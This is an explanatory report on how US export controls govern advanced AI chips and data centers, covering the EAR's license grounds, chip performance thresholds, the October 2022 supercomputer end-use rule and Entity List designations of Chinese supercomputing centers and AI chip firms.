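# From supercomputer end-use controls to data-center authorization programs for AI compute

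## How US export law controls chips, customers and uses

The United States uses export control law to limit who outside its borders can obtain the chips that train and run large AI models. In October 2022 it applied that law to keep advanced chips out of supercomputers in China. Over the next four years the rules expanded to cover data centers in other countries, including who runs them, how they guard their equipment, who rents their computing power and how much. The most recent rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers abroad that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

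Nearly all US export controls on chips, their customers and their uses fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Much of the basic text dates from 1996 and uses shipping terms such as "items", "destinations" and "consignees". Much of the difficulty in the later rules comes from applying those terms to rented computing power.

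Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, anyone may export an item covered by the EAR without a license unless the regulations expressly require one. An exporter therefore has to determine both whether US law covers the item and whether the particular transaction needs a license. An item can be "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction, and still go to most of the world with no paperwork beyond customs forms and records.

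### What the law reaches

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* extends US jurisdiction to all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are, so a US-made server that has been resold four times in Asia is still subject to US law. The regulations also cover foreign-made goods when controlled US parts exceed a set share of the product's value, usually 25 percent. The threshold is 10 percent for a few embargoed or terrorism-listed countries and zero for certain products.

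US export controls cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, so it can happen without the hardware moving. For example, a data center in Malaysia can make a transfer under this definition by putting its existing servers to a new use.

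Export law is harder to apply to a customer in Shenzhen who logs in to a server in Malaysia. The definition of an export refers to shipping or transmitting the item, but here the customer sends data and instructions and gets results back, and no chip crosses a border. BIS (2026) described the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule requires a license when somebody ships the chips or changes their use, so it restricts remote customers indirectly, through controls on the hardware.

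The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to some goods made abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip released in 2022 and the worked example below, in Taiwan. If US law covered only American-made goods and their parts, a good share of the world's AI chips might escape it. The rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR when the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. Essential equipment includes the machines that test the chips. The rule therefore reaches very widely, since advanced chip plants everywhere depend on some American tools or design software.

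The foreign direct product rule comes in several versions. In almost all of them, the item must fall within a product scope, defined by its type and the technologies used to make it, and the transaction must fall within a second scope that depends on the country, the customer or the use. One version applies to organizations marked "footnote 4" on a BIS blacklist, and another to supercomputers in China. The version for advanced computing chips originally covered chips bound for China and now covers chips bound for anywhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope even as it rescinded most of the rest of the January 2025 rule. The foreign direct product rule only establishes jurisdiction, and BIS determines separately, on four grounds, whether a Taiwanese-made chip needs a license.

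### Four grounds for requiring a license

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (A fifth question, about other help that a person gives to weapons projects, matters less for data centers.)

**Classification.** Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a five-character code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other components that contain such chips. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall under EAR99, which covers most ordinary merchandise.

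**Destination.** Whether an export needs a license usually depends on the destination country as well as the item's classification. For many items, BIS publishes a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, and an X in the cell means that a license is required. For AI chips, BIS relies mainly on Country Groups, which are lists of countries that raise a particular concern. Group D:1 is the national security list, D:4 the missile technology list, and D:5 the list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on all three. Macau is not in D:5, so several chip rules name it separately.

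The choice of country list makes a large practical difference. The October 2022 chip controls concerned China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except some that also belong to favored groups. This added the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which were planning large data centers and were not on any arms-embargo list. In November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere.

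BIS can also require a license because of who the customer is. Its main tool for this is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may receive specified items only under license. Conversely, a validated end-user, which BIS has vetted in advance, can receive listed items without a license for each shipment.

A broader test for AI chips depends on where a company is headquartered, whether or not the company is named on a list. Since November 17, 2023, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance to exporters, a license has been required to supply these chips to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the company takes delivery. The rule covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt, for example. BIS first placed this test among its end-use and end-user controls, but in January 2025 it moved the test for the most powerful chips into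 the rules on classification and destination, so the boundaries between the four grounds are administrative and BIS can change them.

**End use.** Finally, an export's purpose may trigger a restriction. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) paired the new chip classifications with a control on items meant for a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer by its computing speed within a given volume. Unless BIS narrows them, end-use and end-user controls apply to everything subject to the EAR, including items on no control list, so they can cover much more than classification-based controls do. License exceptions, which let many ordinary exports proceed without a license, generally do not overcome these controls.

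### What an exporter has to know

End-use controls are weak because the use happens after the sale and is up to someone else. A seller cannot see what a data center in Johor will be running next spring. The regulations therefore forbid "knowingly" supplying a prohibited use or user, and much depends on what "knowingly" covers. The prohibition on shipping a listed item to a listed country does not require that the seller know how the item will be used.

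Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that a fact is true or will become true, according to the definition reproduced in a compliance notice from Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory. BIS may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. According to NYU's Compliance and Enforcement blog, the high-probability wording in the EAR dates to 1996 and targets willful blindness. The same standard has been in American anti-bribery law since 1988, where it covers companies that pay an agent and deliberately avoid asking where the money goes.

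Exporters look for what BIS calls red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that point to an improper use, user or destination. Typical examples are a buyer who won't discuss what the machines are for and a freight forwarder listed as the final customer. A seller who finds a red flag must investigate it before shipping. The standard does not make a seller responsible for a purpose that reasonable inquiry would not have revealed. This seriously limits its use for controlling who rents computing power, because renters are several contracts removed from the chip seller.

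### What happens to an application

Exports that require a license can still be approved, though a license requirement can come close to a ban. Each requirement has a review policy, which sets how officials approach an application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption and weigh the buyer, the use and the safeguards. Under a presumption of approval, anyone in government who objects has to make the case for denial.

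The license review policy can matter more than the license requirement. In the 2023 rule, BIS set a presumption of denial for chips going to Macau and D:5 countries. It set a presumption of approval for the other countries it was adding, except where the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A data-center company in Riyadh and one in Beijing both needed a license for the same chip, but the Riyadh company was generally far more likely to get one. BIS can also change the review policy while keeping the license requirement. It did this in January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for customers in China, provided the applicant met certain conditions (BIS 2026).

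### One crate, four answers

Suppose that in late November 2026 a distributor in Texas has an order from a data-center company in Osaka for 2,000 H100s.

Classification comes first, and the answer is that the chips are on the list, under 3A090. That rules out treating them as ordinary electronics but does not yet tell the distributor whether it can ship. Destination gives a friendlier answer. Japan belongs to none of the groups that trigger the chip controls, so on this ground no license is necessary. (Had the crate been going to a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur, the answer would have flipped that very month.)

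Whether the distributor needs a license can change even if the chips and the address stay the same. If the Osaka company is on the Entity List, the distributor needs a license, and BIS reviews the application under the policy stated in the company's listing. The distributor may also need a license if the company is unlisted and Japanese-owned, but its largest contract is with an AI developer in Shanghai that will rent most of the machines to train a model. If the distributor knows of that contract, it needs a license because of the end use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of the application. If the contract comes a year after delivery, the duty to get a license can fall on the data center.

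The same chip, shipped to the same address, may be unrestricted, or it may be restricted because the chip is on a control list, because the customer is on a restricted-party list, or because of a tenant in the data center. Only the tenant restriction depends on what happens inside the data center.

### Measuring a chip, and then a building

To write rules about "advanced" chips BIS needed a number. The one it uses is total processing performance, or TPP, which it defines in a technical note to 3A090:

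TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, the core operation in neural networks. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. A chip usually has several modes with different bit lengths, and the rule uses the highest resulting TPP.

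An H100, in its fastest version, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so it takes the place of 2 × MacTOPS, and the TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. In 8-bit mode the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The weighting by bit length is meant to prevent designers from changing the score just by quoting speeds at a different precision. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros and can be skipped. BIS counts only the "dense" figure, which doesn't assume any skipping. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold in 3A090, which is 4,800.

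One H100 is nonetheless useless for training a frontier model. At a realistic 40 percent of peak speed, it would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure BIS used in January 2025 to mark out the most heavily trained models, while 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months.

The chips also have to work as one machine. A model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill ten chips, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. Developers therefore split the model across chips, and split the training data across many copies of the model. After each small step, the copies must exchange their updates before the next step can start. Slow connections would leave thousands of expensive chips idle, so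 developers pack the chips close together and join them with very fast cables.

Thirty thousand H100s fill a large industrial building. At 700 watts each, they draw 21 megawatts, excluding cooling, or about as much as 17,000 American homes. A smuggler can carry a chip in a suitcase and needs to fool only one customs officer, but a building like this stays in place for years and has an owner, an address, a power contract and a list of tenants. Officials can inspect it, set conditions on its locks and staff, and ask who is using it. Because the TPP of individual chips can be added together, BIS can also set a limit for a whole site as easily as for a chip, and it did so in November 2026.

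The building is still an imperfect unit of control. An operator can split a cluster between two sites and connect them by fiber, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS therefore counts "linked data centers" together. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips per user than training one, so a limit designed for training can leave much of the use of models unrestricted.

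## The October 2022 rule on chips for Chinese supercomputers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad restrictions on Chinese access to advanced computing on October 7, 2022. Its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) divide the rule into two parts, one covering advanced chips, supercomputers and certain organizations on the Entity List, and the other covering chip-making equipment. The supercomputer provisions are the closest precedent for the later data-center rules because they make the license requirement depend on how much computing power a customer has gathered in one place.

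The American chip designers Nvidia and AMD had some warning because they received notices in late August limiting their exports, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Most other companies had two weeks to read the rule before its chip and supercomputer provisions took effect on October 21. When commenters asked for longer lead times, BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

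### BIS's reasons

BIS justified the rule largely by citing China's weapons work. It said China was using supercomputers and advanced chips to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other missile systems, and to analyze battlefield effects. Countries that have stopped nuclear test explosions depend on such calculations to design and check their warheads.

The other reasons concerned AI. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. BIS wrote that the Chinese military was using advanced computing to speed up its decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also cited AI tools for surveilling Chinese citizens. The agency's evidence was mostly the US government's own earlier findings, including past Entity List decisions.

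One commenter objected that China's military systems mainly use older, less sophisticated chips made in China, which US controls would hardly affect. BIS agreed that this may be true of certain weapons, but said that advanced chips are critical for the supercomputers China uses to design its most advanced weapons. The distinction is fair, because a missile can fly on an old chip even if its designers needed a very large computer to model the flight. BIS did not address the commenter's other point, that China could probably develop advanced chips itself, more slowly and at considerable cost.

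The rule applies whether or not a Chinese supercomputer has a military purpose, so one that forecasts the weather is covered on the same terms as one that models warheads. BIS said China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian research and industry to serve the armed forces, had made it much harder to identify purely civilian uses.

### What counts as a supercomputer

The rule amended the EAR to define a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or at least 200 petaflops in single precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on numbers with fractional parts. Double-precision numbers take up 64 bits and carry about 16 significant digits, while single-precision numbers take up 32 bits and carry about seven. Because the definition uses theoretical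 capacity, a machine qualifies even if it runs below the threshold in practice.

The volume is based on racks, the steel cabinets that hold servers. In a note to the definition, BIS gives the example of a rack 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high. Such a rack takes up 104 cubic feet, so 400 of them fill the envelope and cover 6,400 square feet of floor, about a third more than a professional basketball court. The envelope may include the aisles between racks and may span adjacent floors when a machine occupies more than one.

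Because of the volume limit, the definition depends on how densely the computing power is packed as well as on the total. Without the limit, an official could have argued that a large company's office machines were a supercomputer, since a few hundred thousand desktop computers also add up to 100 petaflops. To qualify, a system that fills the maximum volume has to average about 2.4 double-precision teraflops (trillions of operations per second) per cubic foot, which in practice means racks of fast processors placed close together.

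A second note describes the typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" processor cores, and one commenter asked what that meant. BIS answered that the phrase refers to cores that work in parallel in the same location over a high-speed network, and that it adds no further requirement. Computers connected over long distances through the internet do not meet the definition.

The text is less clear about installations larger than the envelope. A single system that fills 100,000 cubic feet might fall outside the definition because it doesn't fit, or might meet it because a 41,600-cubic-foot block of the system holds 100 petaflops. The second reading makes more sense, since under the first an operator could avoid the rule by building a bigger machine.

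### The license requirement, step by step

The license requirement is in § 744.23 of the EAR, among the end-use controls. It applies in addition to any requirement that follows from an item's classification.

An exporter first checks whether the item is among the chips and computers that the section lists by control-list entry. Some of these entries cover very ordinary goods, such as 3A991 and 4A994, which cover electronics and computers that BIS otherwise restricts mainly for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. 3A991 includes any microprocessor with a clock frequency above 25 megahertz, a speed that personal computers passed in the early 1990s. The section therefore applied to chips far too weak for BIS to restrict by classification. It left out 3A090 and 4A090, the new entries for the most advanced chips and computers, because items under those entries already needed a license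 to go anywhere in China.

The license requirement also depends on the activity. It applies if the item will be used to develop, build, install, operate, maintain, repair or refurbish a supercomputer, or if it will go into a component or equipment for one. The second condition covers a chip throughout the supply chain, from the circuit board to the server to the finished machine.

The rule applies only if the supercomputer is in China or on its way there, but the exporter's customer can be anywhere. For example, it covers a processor sent to a board maker in Thailand if the boards are for a supercomputer in Wuxi.

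These requirements depend on what the exporter knows at the time of shipment. "Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can also notify a company that a particular customer poses an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs a license for that customer. If an official gives the notice by telephone, BIS must send a written one within two working days. A company that receives no notice must still comply with the rest of the section.

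The section overrides every license exception, and officials review license applications under a presumption of denial, even for items that would normally be reviewed more leniently. The regulation allows case-by-case review only for certain chip factories, although the preamble appears to offer it more broadly to American and allied companies with operations in China. A supercomputer that an American company wanted to run in Shanghai would therefore have faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese company's.

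Suppose a company in Suzhou orders 3,000 ordinary server processors from a distributor in California. The processors fall under 3A991, so they can usually be shipped to China without a license. But the distributor learns from the purchase order that the company is building servers for a provincial weather bureau's new supercomputer, which will reach 150 double-precision petaflops in a single hall. The distributor now needs a license and will probably not get it. If the servers were for a bank, the distributor could ship the same processors without one.

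The section also covers the operation, maintenance and repair of machines that were already running, so Chinese centers that had lawfully bought American parts lost their regular supply of replacements. A commenter asked BIS to allow license exceptions for equipment exported before October 7, 2022. BIS refused because parts and components are important to keeping such machines running, and it no longer supported the machines' use in China. Over several years, the loss of replacements may matter as much as the ban on new construction, since parts fail constantly in a machine with thousands of processors.

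BIS expected the supercomputer control to produce about five additional license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new classification-based controls on advanced chips and computers. These figures count only applications, and a company that expects a refusal may never apply. But both sets of controls carried a presumption of denial, so the gap suggests that BIS expected far more transactions to fall under the classification-based controls.

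### Parts made outside the United States

Many supercomputer parts are made in Asia, and § 744.23 applies only to items subject to the EAR. The October 2022 rule therefore added a two-step version of the foreign direct product rule for supercomputers.

The first step is the usual test of whether a company made the item with American technology, software or equipment. Under this rule, the technology or software can fall under any of 18 control-list entries for electronics, computers, telecommunications and encryption. Some of these entries cover ordinary design software and know-how, so most modern chips probably meet this test.

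The second step repeats the end-use test in § 744.23. It requires knowledge that the item will help to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China, or that it will go into a part for one. If the test is met, the item is subject to the EAR, and § 744.23 then determines whether it needs a license.

A seller's knowledge can thus both bring a product under US law and trigger the license requirement. If the Suzhou company orders similar processors with little American content from a Taiwanese manufacturer, US law may not apply to the sale until the manufacturer learns about the weather bureau. At that point, American rules cover the processors and the manufacturer needs an American license to ship them.

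The October rule contained a second new foreign direct product rule, for advanced chips. It covered items that met the performance thresholds described below or belonged to a short list of related technology. This was a much narrower range of products than the supercomputer rule covered, but the chip rule applied to almost any Chinese destination, while the supercomputer rule applied to a single type of end use.

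Commenters warned that foreign manufacturers might not have the information to apply the rule. One listed what a non-US company now had to find out about its own product, including whether anyone would ultimately use it in a supercomputer or to make a part for one. Another predicted that many non-US manufacturers would fail to comply out of ignorance or misunderstanding. BIS agreed that the burden had grown but said companies could rule out most of the foreign direct product rules fairly quickly by answering a series of questions.

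Another commenter asked BIS to exempt the least sensitive goods, arguing that foreign companies would otherwise stop using American technology and tools. BIS declined. A wide product scope makes evasion harder now, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to replace the American software in their factories later.

### The thresholds for individual chips

The same rule created entry 3A090 for advanced chips. In its 2022 form, the entry covered chips that met two thresholds. First, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to reach 4,800. This product was an early version of TPP. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with chips other than its working memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This rate measured how well chips work as a group.

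Nvidia's A100, the company's main data-center chip before the H100, just meets both thresholds. Nvidia gives its 16-bit speed as 312 trillion operations per second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, which is 4 percent above the first threshold. Nvidia (2020) puts the direct bandwidth between two A100s at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS probably chose these numbers with the A100's specifications in mind.

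Shipping an A100 to China therefore required a license whether the buyer was a supercomputing center or a bank, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Whether a weaker chip needed a license depended on its intended use, as with the processors for Suzhou.

The two controls worked together most clearly on chips that narrowly missed 3A090. A chip as fast as an A100 at arithmetic, but with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, did not meet 3A090's second criterion and could generally go to a Chinese company without a license. But if the seller knew the company was assembling enough of them for a supercomputer, § 744.23 required a license. A manufacturer could design chips to stay below the thresholds, but its customers still faced a limit on how many they could put in one hall.

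### How many A100s make a supercomputer

The answer depends on which of the chip's speeds one uses. Nvidia publishes two for double precision. The A100's general-purpose circuits perform 9.7 trillion operations per second, and its Tensor Cores, which are circuits specialized for multiplying large tables of numbers, perform 19.5 trillion. In single precision the general-purpose circuits also reach 19.5 trillion. The number of chips is the threshold divided by the speed, rounded up:

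100 petaflops ÷ 19.5 teraflops = 100,000 ÷ 19.5 ≈ 5,129 chips

| Published A100 speed | Trillion operations per second | Threshold | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision, general circuits | 9.7 | 100 petaflops | 10,310 |
| Double precision, Tensor Cores | 19.5 | 100 petaflops | 5,129 |
| Single precision, general circuits | 19.5 | 200 petaflops | 10,257 |

The definition refers to maximum theoretical capacity, so the Tensor Core figure is the natural one to use for double precision. A machine has to meet only one of the two thresholds, so the smallest number of chips that meets either one is enough, and about 5,100 A100s qualify as a supercomputer. The ordinary processors in the servers add a few percent to the capacity, so a real machine would need slightly fewer A100s.

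The A100 also has a mode called TF32, which runs at 156 trillion operations per second and which Nvidia describes as accelerating the processing of single-precision data. If that speed counted as single precision, 1,283 chips would be enough to meet the definition. It probably does not count, because TF32 accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. The definition doesn't settle the point, however, and the answer could determine whether a cluster of 2,000 A100s requires a license.

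The chips must also fit within the rule's volume limit. At eight to a server, 5,129 A100s need 642 servers. If aisles take up half of the permitted volume, there is room for 200 racks, each of which must hold three or four servers. That is dense but not unusual, so the volume limit would rarely exempt an operator who had enough chips in a purpose-built hall.

### Why the measure fits AI training poorly

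Supercomputer designers have long measured their machines in double precision because the machines run simulations that need the extra digits. A simulation of an explosion, for example, advances in a very large number of tiny time steps, each starting from the results of the last, so small rounding errors can accumulate until the answer is useless. Training a neural network tolerates rounding errors much better because it makes many small, noisy corrections to the model's parameters, and an error in one of them hardly matters. Developers therefore do most of the arithmetic with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, on which the chips run far faster.

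The A100 can perform 19.5 trillion operations per second in double precision and 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 times as many. A cluster of 4,500 A100s has about 88 petaflops in both double and single precision, so it is not a supercomputer under the EAR. In 16-bit arithmetic it has 1,400 petaflops. At 40 percent of that peak, it could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, in roughly a week. At that rate it would need between five and six years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS later used for the most heavily trained models. The cluster is small by 2026 standards, but it would have been a serious AI machine in 2022.

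Inside China, this mattered mainly for chips just below the 3A090 thresholds, because 3A090 already covered every A100. A Beijing AI company could buy 4,500 chips with the A100's arithmetic performance and slower links, and neither control would apply unless the company was on a restricted list or had a military use for them. The chip control measured the arithmetic relevant to AI, but only for each chip separately. Only the supercomputer control added up the chips, and it measured a different kind of arithmetic.

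Chip designers could widen this gap. If one cut the A100's double- and single-precision speeds to a tenth and left the 16-bit circuits unchanged, a buyer could put more than 51,000 of the chips in one hall before it met the rule's definition of a supercomputer. The chips would lose little that matters for training.

The volume limit raises a similar problem. Groups of chips that train separate copies of a model have to exchange updates only once per step, and a step can take several seconds. A signal takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber, so with enough fiber the groups can be in separate buildings without slowing training much. Three halls with 4,500 A100s each could train one model, although none of them would count as a supercomputer on its own. Even if the three together are a single "system", which is debatable, they do not fit in 41,600 cubic feet.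 BIS's answer about closely coupled cores doesn't resolve the case either, because the halls are not quite in the same location, but they are also not joined over the internet across long distances.

The fixed threshold becomes easier to reach with each generation of scientific chips. Nvidia rates the H100's Tensor Cores at 67 trillion double-precision operations per second, so about 1,500 of those chips are enough. One commenter complained that reaching the threshold was already "not difficult". BIS set it with nuclear-weapons laboratories in mind, but in time the computing center of a mid-sized university would meet it too.

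The definition measures double-precision capacity in one place, which is sensible for weapons modeling. But BIS had also cited military AI as a reason for the rule. For that purpose the supercomputer control was a backstop that worked only when a cluster happened to exceed a threshold set in the wrong units for measuring AI capacity.

### The extension to Macau

The original rule applied to supercomputers in China, and the United States treats Macau as a separate destination for export purposes. Supercomputers in Macau therefore fell outside § 744.23 for almost three months, until January 17, 2023, when BIS added Macau to the supercomputer control, the new foreign direct product rules and the license requirements for advanced chips.

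BIS gave two reasons for extending the controls to Macau. Goods sent to Macau, a Special Administrative Region of China, could easily end up on the mainland, and China had invested heavily in a special economic zone to develop semiconductors there. Shipments already on the dock or on their way to a port of export could continue without a license if the export, reexport or transfer took place before February 16. BIS did not expect the change to affect its paperwork estimates, which suggests that it was closing off a route before much trade used it.

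In October 2023 BIS widened the supercomputer control again, to all countries in group D:5, but the control still depended on where the machine was located. A commenter had pointed out that Chinese users could rent computing power elsewhere, and BIS was still looking for a way to address this.

### What exporters found unclear

Several questions to BIS concerned the word "used", because exporters wanted to know which items in a supercomputing center count besides processors. One question covered storage devices, office networks, air conditioning and equipment that protects against voltage dips. BIS agreed that an item falls outside the section if it plays no part in the listed activities, but said that it takes "an expansive view" of what developing and producing a supercomputer involve. It left exporters to analyze, for instance, how a manufacturer's office network relates to the machines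 the company builds.

BIS's answer on storage added to the confusion. A commenter wanted confirmation that free-standing data storage is not a "component" under the section. BIS disagreed, but then stated that such equipment is not a computer or a component of one. In the next sentence, it stated that the equipment does count as a component for part of the same section, so an exporter of disk arrays could find support for either view.

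Another commenter worried that the rule could block the sale of a standard laptop if somebody were "using" it in a supercomputer. BIS responded that the technical parameters were clear. They mostly make clear what counts as a supercomputer, but not when a laptop is being "used" in one. BIS told resellers that merely selling a supercomputer is not one of the prohibited activities, although a reseller who knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur can still be liable.

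The rule was hardest to apply to data centers that grew. A Chinese data center might have 60 petaflops when an exporter checks it and 110 a year later, after its operator has quietly added equipment from other suppliers. A signed statement of the center's capacity would then be out of date. The commenter who raised this problem feared that exporters would have to collect a new statement from every computer installation in China for every sale. BIS said that it did not expect this, but that exporters should evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, look at public sources and market data, and investigate further when something seems wrong.

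This standard is fair, but it leaves a gap because each supplier sees only its own sales. An operator who buys from five suppliers may never give any of them reason to suspect a supercomputer. The commenter proposed that the government publish a list of the installations it was worried about. BIS replied that it had begun to do this in the October rule, which tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, and that it would add more supercomputer operators as it identified them.

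## Supercomputing centers and AI chip firms on the Entity List, 2015 to December 2022

BIS had been adding Chinese supercomputer operators to the Entity List for more than seven years before it wrote a rule about supercomputers. With the list, exporters avoid most of the guesswork of an end-use control, because they need a license to sell to a listed customer however it plans to use the goods. But the government has to identify each organization first and then keep track of it.

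The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury are also members. The committee can add an organization by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so entries tend to accumulate. To add one, it must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The published reasons are often only a few sentences long.

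### The listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021

The first of these listings, in BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), covered the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers for the centers, and BIS believed that both were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". Suppliers now needed a license to send any of the four organizations anything subject to the EAR, but officials would review applications case by case, so a sale could still be approved. The same rule set a presumption of denial for seven people and businesses that BIS linked to the Haqqani Network, a terrorist organization.

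BIS gave no advance notice, explaining that a warning would tempt the organizations to stock up, set up aliases or change addresses before the listing took effect. By 2019, NUDT had still obtained goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that weren't on the list, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). BIS added the alias and the addresses. The revised entry also lists a presumption of denial where the 2015 entry had case-by-case review, but BIS explained only the alias and address changes.

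The 2019 rule's main purpose was to list five organizations that built supercomputers or designed chips. BIS identified the computer maker Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and NUDT as the three leaders of China's exascale program. An exascale machine performs 10^18 operations per second, ten times the double-precision threshold that BIS adopted in October 2022. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and the Jiangnan institute belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army.

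The other three were the chip company Higon and two firms in Chengdu, and BIS listed them because of who owned them. Sugon held a majority of Higon, and Higon held stakes in both Chengdu firms, one of which designed server processors. BIS said the three posed a significant risk but did not accuse any of them of a specific act.

In April 2021 BIS added four more national centers, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. The Wuxi center had set a world speed record in 2016 with a machine built on Chinese-designed processors, which may be why BIS listed designers and centers together. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for all seven, that they supported China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of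 mass destruction programs, without specifying which of these each center supported.

Some of the entries suggest that the centers served a wider range of users. An alias of the Shenzhen center is "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", and one of the Zhengzhou center's addresses is a room in a university institute for drug research. The license requirement applies regardless of who uses a center, so the loss of American parts affects pharmacologists who rely on the machine as well as any weapons designers.

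### Footnote 4

These listings generally did not cover supercomputer parts made in Asia. BIS acknowledged this gap in its October 2022 rule, writing that conventional controls would not effectively limit the American contribution to these organizations' computing. It therefore marked 28 existing entries with "footnote 4", which subjects the listed organization to a special foreign direct product rule.

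This rule covers a foreign-made item if it meets both a product test and a customer test. The product test is essentially the one in the supercomputer rule and uses the same 18 control-list entries. Footnote 1, an older designation that BIS used for Huawei, uses 16. The two additional entries cover encryption software and technology, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded in EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls* that they could extend the rule to a wider range of foreign goods.

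The customer test is met if the seller knows that a footnote 4 organization is a party to the deal, for example as the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. It is also met if the seller knows that the item will go into, or be used to develop or produce, a part or piece of equipment that such an organization makes, buys or orders.

Suppose the Jinan center orders memory modules from a South Korean company that makes them with American machines but few American parts. Before October 21, 2022, the company could generally ship them without a license, even though the center had been on the Entity List since 2021. After that date, footnote 4 required one. If the center instead ordered finished servers from an assembler, the Korean company would still need a license to supply the modules if it knew the servers were for the center. This would be true even if the modules were slow and the servers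 were for payroll, because footnote 4, unlike the supercomputer end-use control, applies whether or not a supercomputer is involved and regardless of destination.

Sixteen of the 28 organizations, including all seven national centers, came from the 2015, 2019 and 2021 listings described above. The others included three universities, several chip companies, and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFLYTEK. All 28 had already needed licenses for American goods, so in practice the change affected what they could buy from suppliers outside the United States.

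### The 36 additions of December 2022

On December 15, 2022, BIS announced 36 new entries, 35 in China and one in Japan, which took effect the next day. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) explains why each group was added. Supplying any of the 36 with items subject to the EAR requires a license, with a presumption of denial.

| Organizations | Number | Stated ground | Footnote 4 |
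|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip developers, makers and sellers, including Cambricon | 21 | Acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items to support China's military modernization; being, or having close ties to, government organizations that support the military and defense industry | Yes |
| Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and a Shanghai chip research center | 2 | Acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items to support military modernization | No |
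| Aerospace, automation and technology organizations | 7 | The same, with ties to hypersonic weapons, missile parts and the modeling of weapons damage | No |
| Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage | 3 | Risk of diversion to listed companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision | No |
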